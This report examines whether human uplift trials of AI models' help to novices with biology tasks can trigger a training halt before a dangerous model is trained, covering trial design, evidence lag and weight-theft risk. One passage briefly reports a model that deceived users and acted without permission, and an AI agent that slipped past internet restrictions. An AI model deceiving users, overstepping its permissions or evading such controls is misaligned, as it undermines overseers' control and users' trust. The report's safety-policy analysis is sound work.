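# Can human uplift trials trigger a halt before a dangerous AI model is trained?

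## What uplift trials and training halts are

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model helps people perform a task. Researchers run such trials on ordinary work, but the ones that matter for safety policy test whether a model would help people do something dangerous, for instance by bringing someone with no laboratory training closer to making a biological weapon. Most of these models are large language models, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and other data and then answer questions, write code or plan work on request.

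A training halt is a decision to stop making a model before the work is complete. Its purpose is to keep a dangerous model from existing, but researchers can only run an uplift trial on a model they already have. This makes it awkward to base a halt on a trial showing that a model helps people too much, though the idea seems natural because uplift trials give fairly direct evidence about one kind of danger.

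### An invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 200 adults who have never worked in a laboratory. They randomly choose 100 who may use an AI model and the internet. The other 100, the control group, may use only the internet. Everyone gets eight weeks, the same equipment and the same task, growing a culture of harmless cells that passes a quality check. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be keener or better educated. It spreads such differences across both groups, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the model.

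Before the trial starts, the researchers publish its primary outcome, the one measure that will decide the result. Here, that is the share of participants in each group whose culture passes. Fixing it in advance keeps them from trying many measures afterwards and reporting whichever looks best.

At the end, 30 people in the model group have succeeded and 20 in the control group. The uplift, as a ratio, is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A different 200 people would have produced a slightly different ratio, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here the interval is roughly 0.9 to 2.5. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so these results are about as consistent with a useless model as with one that doubles a beginner's chances. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the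 interval would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.9, which excludes 1. The interval is much wider when successes are rare. If 3 people in 100 had succeeded against 2 in 100, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would be about 0.3 to 9.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions and computer exercises to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the low end is a large effect. The design was not purely random, however, because 10 of the 57 participants alternated between working with the models and working without them.

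### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. The interviewees described control groups that had basic internet search, other software or human experts to consult. The same model's measured uplift depends on which of these the control group has.

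The control group may also use an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make a piece of software run faster using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but it would be a risky basis for a safety rule, because each new model might look only modestly better than the last while the total help from AI kept growing. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

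Measured uplift also depends on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In this report, "uplift" always refers to gains by people. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has also used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants.

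### Planning trials and wet-lab trials

Uplift trials in biology are either wet-lab trials, in which participants do physical laboratory work, or planning trials, in which they only write plans or answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a wet-lab trial that set beginners tasks such as cell culture. Zhang and colleagues ran a planning trial.

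Anthropic has run both planning trials and a wet-lab trial. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the planning trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and biodefence experts graded the plans. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than people with only the internet and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic's 2024 wet-lab pilot, which used basic laboratory protocols, found no sign of uplift. But it had eight participants, and both groups did surprisingly well, so it is weak evidence either way.

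A planning trial is quicker and easier to run than a laboratory trial, but it leaves out the laboratory work, which takes materials, persistence and skill that comes largely from practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says the evidence so far suggests that models help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A high score in a planning trial is therefore a reason to worry about the laboratory, but it does not measure what would happen there.

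Biological weapons are the usual example, and Anthropic gives two reasons. A virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike a more local weapon, and advances elsewhere in biotechnology have lowered some of the material barriers that once protected everyone by default. Knowledge and skill therefore make up a larger share of the remaining barriers, and a model might supply both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving models are already lowering the expertise needed for misuse. Anthropic considers the risk low-probability but high-impact and says its own staff disagree about its size. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that running a realistic study, or even publishing its results, might breach national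 security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and extrapolate to the dangerous task.

The models in these trials usually have their safeguards switched off. A commercial model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters often block dangerous questions and answers. If these stay on, a trial measures the model and its protections together. That may be the right measurement for a company deciding whether its product is safe to sell, but a halt rule is about the model without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail and a thief could remove them. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Outside researchers who want to test a company's unprotected model need the company's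 help.

### From base training to release

Developers make a model in stages. The first is base training, also known as pre-training, which gradually adjusts the model to the patterns in billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints.

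Base training produces a base model, which knows a great deal but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into something that follows instructions, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Developers typically go back and forth between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, then add safeguards and other software and release the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 a growing part of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer, so a base model may be a poor guide to the finished model.

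Testers have different things to work with at each point along this line:

| Point | What exists | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before base training | A design, a dataset and a computing budget | Forecast; there is no model to test |
| During base training | Checkpoints of the base model | Run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks, with no human participants) |
| During post-training | A series of increasingly usable versions | Run benchmarks, or small trials on a version that will soon be out of date |
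| After training, before release | The finished model, with or without safeguards | Run a full planning or wet-lab trial |
| After release | The public product and its updates | Run trials, with outsiders usually limited to the protected version |

Benchmarks can be run at almost any point in a model's development because a computer can repeat them overnight on the next version. An uplift trial needs new participants each time. An expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues complained that reviewers ask for a trial to be rerun on another model as if it were "a static benchmark that you can just rerun".

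### Halt rules

A halt rule is an advance agreement to stop AI training when a stated condition holds. It specifies what is measured, the level that triggers the halt, and which activity then stops. For example, a company might agree to stop training any model more capable than the one tested if a wet-lab trial finds an uplift ratio of 2 or more on a named set of tasks, compared with an internet-only group.

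The 2 in that sentence is the trigger level, the amount of uplift measured in a trial at which the rule takes effect. It may differ from the danger level, the amount of uplift at which whoever sets the rule judges a model too dangerous to exist under present protections. The danger level depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well society could withstand one, so better defences against pandemics would raise it. Whoever sets the rule may set the trigger level below the danger level, and must also decide which figure from the trial to compare with the trigger level. In the invented trial, the estimate was 1.5 and the interval reached 2.5, so a rule with a trigger level of 2 would take effect if it used the top of the interval but not if it used the estimate.

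A halt can also depend on a measure other than uplift. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", an international system to block any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A developer can calculate how much computing power a run will use before it begins, but nobody can work out a trial result that early. However, computing power is only a rough proxy for danger.

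AI companies' own safety policies resemble a halt rule in outline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the scheme they use, a company names a measurable indicator of risk and sets a threshold for it. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company's protections must meet a matching standard, and if they cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until they do. The median score was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Such a policy is not a halt rule, because the company can continue after a model reaches the threshold.

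So far, thresholds have mostly led to stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons, so it added safeguards and released the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy, and that this required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting that policy in August, so it may change.

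### Stopping training and stopping release

People often use "pause" to mean either halting a model's release or halting training. Halting a release keeps the finished model from the public, but the company's staff may still use it and the company can go on training it. Halting training stops the process that would produce a more capable model. The distinction matters if a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it.

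In September 2026, OpenAI both cancelled a model's release and paused training. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation halted only the release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later models from it. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after an AI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The two decisions concerned different models, and neither followed from an uplift trial.

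In practice there are more than two gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A trial on a finished model could directly inform the decisions about internal and external deployment. The training that produced the model is over by then, so the result could only halt further training of that model or the training of another one.

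## How long an uplift trial takes and how far models move meanwhile

A halt rule based on uplift trials has no evidence to use until the first result arrives. The evidence lag is the time from the end of a model's training to a usable trial result for it. This can include trial design, ethics approval, recruitment, running the sessions, analysis, publication and the decision that follows.

If researchers know in advance that they will want a trial, they can choose the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants while the company is still training the model. The sessions and everything after them have to wait until the model is finished. A team that starts from nothing at that point will take much longer than one that already has a laboratory and a list of volunteers.

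### The Active Site trial

The best-documented uplift trial is a wet-lab study that Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. A METR researcher who helped run it wrote that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. They had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit enough participants who were free for eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, though the researcher thinks a shortage of skilled staff holds back such trials more than money does.

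The team recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The two groups worked in separate spaces over 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

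The five tasks together imitate the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The primary outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

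| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The uplift ratio on the primary outcome was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result alone is consistent with models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant, although growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. People with models also finished it about six days sooner.

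Because so few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They conclude that the help was probably modest and that an uplift above about 2.6 is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand, but several alternative versions gave similar pooled estimates.

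After more than a year of work, a halt rule with a trigger level of 2 would have taken effect if it used the top of either interval, which is 2.62 in both cases, but not if it used either estimate.

The team chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, but the real rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using the same statistical test as the team's planning, would require about 350 people in each group. Active Site fitted 153 people into one laboratory by running a morning and an afternoon session. The same laboratory would need five rounds of eight weeks to get through 700 people, or more than nine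 months of sessions. A halt rule that requires a clear result on a rare outcome therefore either lengthens the lag or needs several laboratories working at once.

### From the last session to a decision

The sessions took 58 days, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The whole process, from first session to publication, took just under eight months. The evidence lag was longer than that, because the models available on the first day had already finished training.

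A halt rule need not wait for a paper. The primary outcome is a count of people who finished three tasks, and a small team with its analysis code ready could probably produce it within a few weeks of the last session. Hong and colleagues had registered their analysis plan and written the code before they learned which participant was in which group. Most of the six months probably went on work that a halt rule doesn't need, such as the secondary analyses and the writing. The safety review would be harder to skip, because an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks before authorising publication. A confidential report to whoever enforces the rule would avoid the need for that review, but everyone else would have to take the result on trust.

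Disputes over the definition of success could also cause delay. On the second day, Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for the pipetting task because so few participants were passing the original one and moving on. After the sessions ended, they lowered the quantity of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, since they had only been able to supply participants with small amounts of DNA. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so there is no reason to suspect bias. But if a training run worth billions of dollars had depended on the trial, the company's lawyers could easily have used these changes to dispute the result.

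The last part of the lag is the decision. The Active Site trial gives no date for it because the team wanted to inform policy in general, not decide whether to stop a particular training run. An agreed halt rule should make this part short, since the condition and the consequence are already written down. Without one, discussion begins when the result arrives. The METR researcher argues that filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows that they are necessary. For a halt, someone likewise has to work out beforehand which jobs to stop and who has the authority to stop them.

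### What changed in eight months

According to METR, AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. While the Active Site trial was running, companies launched four new frontier models (those among the most capable at the time). Two came from the three companies whose models the participants were using. The researchers added both as they came out, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the trial had only 12 sessions with GPT-5 and five with Opus 4.1. It would therefore have provided almost no evidence for applying a halt rule to GPT-5.

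More models came out while the team analysed its data. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a Hindustan Times article from May 2026, counted four new frontier models with better biological abilities in the six months before publication.

General measures of progress also rose. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, or about 9 points in eight months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-5 are 24 points apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.9 times in eight months. Neither figure measures uplift. A model can gain points on an index through better mathematics or programming without becoming more useful to a beginner in a laboratory,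 so these figures don't show whether models improved at the particular skills that the Active Site participants needed.

### Why the novices failed

There is now some evidence that it did. In a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a policy research organisation, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrates on the DNA assembly task, where the model group had done slightly worse than the internet group.

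That task starts at a computer, where participants had to work out which fragments to combine from a bank of 17 DNA fragments, and by what method, before doing any lab work. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

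Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Judging by their last attempts, 27 of the 60 combined the wrong fragments, and another four had the right fragments but used the wrong method. That leaves only 29 people who attempted something that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

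Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had already made a wrong choice during planning. Rodriguez and colleagues trace much of this to the models, which often gave incorrect advice. But the models may not have misled all 31, since some may have misread good advice or never asked for any. Hong and colleagues, who ran the original trial, also report that models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong reagents.

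Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, such as recommending the wrong fragments and the wrong method for joining them. The older models also coped much less well with badly written questions, which matters because beginners write a lot of those. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, had told the Hindustan Times in May that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

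Suppose a newer model had steered all 60 people to the right fragments and the right method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, against 18% in the internet group. The ratio for DNA assembly would have been about 1.75, compared with about 0.85 in the trial. This estimate is optimistic, because Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%, and people who chose badly at the computer may also have been clumsier at the bench. Still, better advice alone could mean that models nearly double a beginner's chances on a task where they had seemed useless.

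The original result was a sound measurement of models from mid-2025, and the same reanalysis supports the finding that those models gave little help. The result went out of date because one of the reasons for that finding disappeared. Readers can't foresee this from a final success rate alone, because it counts failures caused by bad advice, which the next model may fix, together with failures caused by poor manual technique. The conversations and notebooks the researchers had kept made it possible to tell the two apart, but the reanalysis appeared on 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session.

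A finding of large uplift would mostly still hold for later models, since a more capable model is unlikely to be worse at the same task. A finding of little uplift applies to the models in the trial and becomes weaker evidence as models improve, so the evidence lag does the most harm when people treat an old, reassuring result as permission to continue.

A trial's result can also become outdated while the model stays the same. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first and then succeed after six months of learning to use AI. The METR researcher adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial in a model's first weeks, when the result would be most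 useful for a halt rule, is therefore likely to understate what people will eventually do with that model.

### When the model changes during the trial

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached. Together, the interviewees had worked on 16 uplift trials, with a median of 110 participants. Only one worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

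Several difficulties in running uplift trials come from the pace of AI development. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a public model had started refusing far more requests. The company had updated it under the same name, and the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewee said that a researcher who missed such a change during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

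The harm from a model update during a trial depends on who gets it and when. If everyone in the model group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a system that changed during the trial rather than a single model. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the trial no longer has one treatment to measure. Both problems are a considerable risk in an eight-week trial but unlikely in a study that lasts an afternoon.

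The interviewees' main remedy is a fixed snapshot, a version that the company promises to keep unchanged until the trial is over. Outside researchers depend on the company for this. A snapshot seems the better choice for a halt rule, which requires evidence about a particular model. Active Site instead added new releases as they appeared, so its result is closer to an estimate of what a beginner could have done that summer with the best models on the market. That may be nearer to the real danger, but a regulator couldn't attribute the result to a single model.

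Long trials also give the control group more chances to break the rules and use AI, which is easier to get than a trial drug. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. As AI spreads into ordinary software, it will become harder to keep a control group away from it for eight weeks.

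### Faster designs

Planning trials are the quickest. Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and Anthropic's planning trials took two days at most. Trials this short have kept up with the models. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic ran a trial of Mythos, one of its 2026 models, with experts who had doctorates. Those using Mythos worked much faster and wrote better protocols for difficult virology experiments than those who had only the internet, although every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. No comparable wet-lab result for 2026 models seems to have appeared. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

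A planning trial omits laboratory work, and some evidence suggests that this is a serious loss. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description. But the reanalysis found that most of those who failed at DNA assembly had made their mistake at the computer, which a planning trial could have caught in an afternoon. Researchers could therefore measure hands-on success rates once, in a long trial, and then retest only the planning steps with each new model. The weak point is the hands-on rate, because it comes from people who had already got the planning right and may be more skilled than the rest. A newer model might also improve that rate by diagnosing mistakes from photographs.

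Another option is a small wet-lab trial with a short task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The task, which takes about three days, was to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the total for the o1 group rose to four. The paper gives a total of three for the control group but describes only one further success, which would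 make two.

The pilot was not especially fast, either. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that such studies can take months to plan and run, and their paper appeared in December 2025, a year after OpenAI released o1. A three-day task shortens only the time participants spend in the laboratory. It also has to be easy enough for beginners to attempt, and Romero-Severson and colleagues found theirs too easy, because most of the control group could manage it with some help. If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, a trial can detect little uplift. Active Site had the opposite problem, because its tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished.

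Counting intermediate steps gives a signal with fewer participants, and perhaps earlier in the trial, because partial progress is more common than complete success. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps and found that more people in the model group than in the control group reached 21 of them. Depending on the task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models had helped people get further. But someone who gets halfway to producing a virus has not produced one, so whoever writes the halt rule would have to decide how much partial progress should count. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest splitting the procedure into independent segments, so that a person who fails the first can still attempt the second and every participant provides evidence about every stage.

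The METR researcher proposes running an in-depth trial about every six months, perhaps more often later, instead of trying to test every model. Companies would still benchmark each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks can still be trusted. A regular schedule would keep a trained team and a working laboratory in place, which would remove much of the delay before the first session. But each model would have to wait for the next trial to start. If trials begin every six months and each takes eight months to report, as Active Site's did, the evidence lag is eight to 14 months, depending on when training ends. If the team instead handed over the primary outcome a month after the last session, the lag would be three to nine months.

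The METR researcher limits the proposal to decisions that a company can largely reverse. If a trial finds that a model already on sale is riskier than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The researcher says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases and for cases where too much is at stake between trials. A halt rule is meant for such cases, since tightening a product's safeguards doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

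For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, the researcher suggests a "continuous" trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. Researchers would randomly assign each newcomer to one of the current models or to the internet alone. A new model could enter the trial within days, without waiting for 153 people to be free on the same date. A result would still require eight weeks of sessions and enough participants. A laboratory of Active Site's size handles about 150 participants every eight weeks. Split between two models and a control group, that is about 50 people each, and at a success rate of 6%, about three in each group would finish the core tasks. Telling the models apart would therefore take many months. The researchers would also have to keep recruiting control participants, because the internet would have changed since earlier ones took part.

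Putting several models into one trial spreads the cost. The METR researcher points out that most of the expense is fixed, so adding a model for existing participants is straightforward. That is true if everyone may use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, but then researchers can't tell which model produced the uplift. To find out, they have to assign a separate group to each model, as METR did in its pilot with two Anthropic models. This was practical for METR because each run took eight hours of a person's time and almost everyone could make some measurable progress. Adding groups is much more expensive when the task is eight weeks of laboratory work with a 6% success rate.

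Some preparation could also be shared or automated. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a common library of tested tasks, so that teams need not write their own, and one proposed using AI agents as stand-in participants in pilot studies. Agents can work through a draft task overnight and reveal badly written instructions or unintended shortcuts. But they may not behave as people do, and Paskov and colleagues treat them as an aid to designing the trial, not a substitute for it. Agents also probably would not have warned Active Site of its worst surprise, which was how few human beginners could assemble the DNA and produce the virus.

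## The argument that trial results always come too late

A wet-lab trial can take eight months to report, and AI companies finish new models every few months. It is tempting to conclude that no halt rule could ever rest on such trials. The argument has four premises:

1. A trial can test only a model that exists.
2. The result of the trial arrives months after that model is finished.
3. Only a trial of the dangerous model itself can show that it is dangerous.
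4. The harm that a halt should prevent begins once the dangerous model has been trained.

If all four are true, no trial can trigger a halt in time.

The reasoning is valid, and it would still be valid without premise 2. If harm begins the day training ends, and no evidence can exist before that day, then even a trial that took one afternoon would be too late. The length of the evidence lag matters only if the evidence can come from another model, or if some time passes between the end of training and the start of harm. Anyone who proposes faster trials as the remedy assumes at least one of these.

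Premise 1 is true by definition, although a model exists earlier than people tend to assume. Volunteers could in principle work with a checkpoint from halfway through base training. Premise 2 is a measured fact about wet-lab trials, though trials of planning tasks can take only days. Anthropic (2026), explaining a new version of its safety policy, wrote that the wet-lab evidence it had sought was still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

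### Whether the evidence has to come from the dangerous model

Premise 3 is false if people can have good reason to believe that a model will be dangerous without running a trial on it. This might happen in five ways. A large uplift from a finished model could justify stopping the training of its successors. A halt rule with a trigger level below the danger level would take effect while the tested model is still tolerable. Researchers could run trials on smaller models or on checkpoints and extrapolate to the full-sized model. They could estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes. Experts could also forecast the uplift before training begins.

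All of these rely on inference from one model to another instead of measurement, so premise 3 is true only if "show" means "measure directly". Companies have already acted on weaker evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. It added the safeguards anyway, as with Claude Opus 4.

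Anthropic also admits that its own uncertainty was a weak basis for persuading other companies and governments to act. This gives premise 3 some practical force. Anthropic could add those safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost, whereas abandoning a training run could waste billions of dollars. A company facing that loss will probably demand a direct measurement of the model, which it cannot get before the model is trained.

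### When the harm begins

Premise 4 is the least secure, at least for biological misuse. A model on a company's servers does not make a weapon by itself. Someone who wants to do harm has to get access to it, mainly by using the public product, working for the company, stealing the model's weights, or downloading weights the company has published. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

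Most people would use the public product. The company runs a closed model on its own machines, so it can watch for suspicious use, block accounts, strengthen its filters or withdraw the model. Because of this control, the METR researcher tolerates late results for releases that a company can largely reverse, unless the stakes between trials are too high or the next trial is too far away.

Another limit is that a company can withdraw a model but not the help the model has already given. Someone who obtained a working protocol before the filters improved would still have it. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker needs a single document or continuing advice. Hong and colleagues report that participants with model access in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which suggests that a beginner would want help throughout. Cutting off a beginner halfway would do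 some good, but a trained biologist who needed one answer would already have it.

Company staff usually get access to a model before the public does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that tests before public release don't prevent this if internal use has already begun. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that the models behind the major chatbots spend months inside the company before release. The METR researcher's estimate of days or a few weeks is shorter because it starts from the end of training, while AI Frontiers includes testing and refinement.

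A company could wait for a trial's result during the internal stage. It would let only the trial's participants and a handful of staff use the finished model, and release it only if the result was reassuring. The evidence lag would cost the company eight months of sales, but ordinary misuse could not begin in the meantime. Premise 4 would therefore be false for everyone except insiders and people who stole the model.

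### Stolen and published weights

Withdrawing a product ends the risk from its customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from employees. But METR points out in its 2025 essay that once a company has trained a model, merely having the weights creates a risk of theft, even if the company never trains or uses the model again. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or release. This is the best argument for halting training even though halting the release would be easier.

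Copying and running weights also takes far fewer resources than producing them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. Normal training also leaves copies in many places, because developers run the model on many machines at once and save many checkpoints.

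Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, concludes that verifying the deletion of a model is an unsolved problem. His main concern is rival governments, which would want proof. A company that deleted its copies after a bad trial result couldn't prove to others that it had done so, but it would still remove most of the danger, provided that nobody had already taken a copy.

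The companies are also not well protected against the most capable thieves. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says leading AI companies could not withstand a state that made them a priority target. The speaker gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. This shows weak internal controls, though the documents were not model weights. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

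However, the people who could steal a model are mostly not the novices these trials study. A state with its own biologists gains less from a model in relative terms than a beginner does, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Beginners would benefit only if the thief sold or leaked the copy, so a halt rule based on novice uplift and justified by the risk of theft has to assume that this would happen.

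In its assessment of its own 2026 models, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model does not cross the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but calls this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards, which is the version a thief could end up with, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

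So premise 4 should be that a risk begins when training ends, and that its size depends on security. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft is 3% a year. The chance of theft during an eight-month lag is then about 2%. Many people would accept that if a stolen copy would somewhat improve beginners' odds of success in a laboratory, but not if it could lead to a pandemic. The premise becomes stronger as the danger level rises, and it is strongest for the models that a halt rule is meant to prevent.

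Published weights are different because the company chooses when to publish. After publication, developers cannot monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise, so at first the risk comes mostly from well-resourced groups. But one group that removes the safeguards can pass the altered model to many others. A developer can wait for a trial result before publishing, and if the result is bad, keeping the weights private would be enough unless someone steals them.

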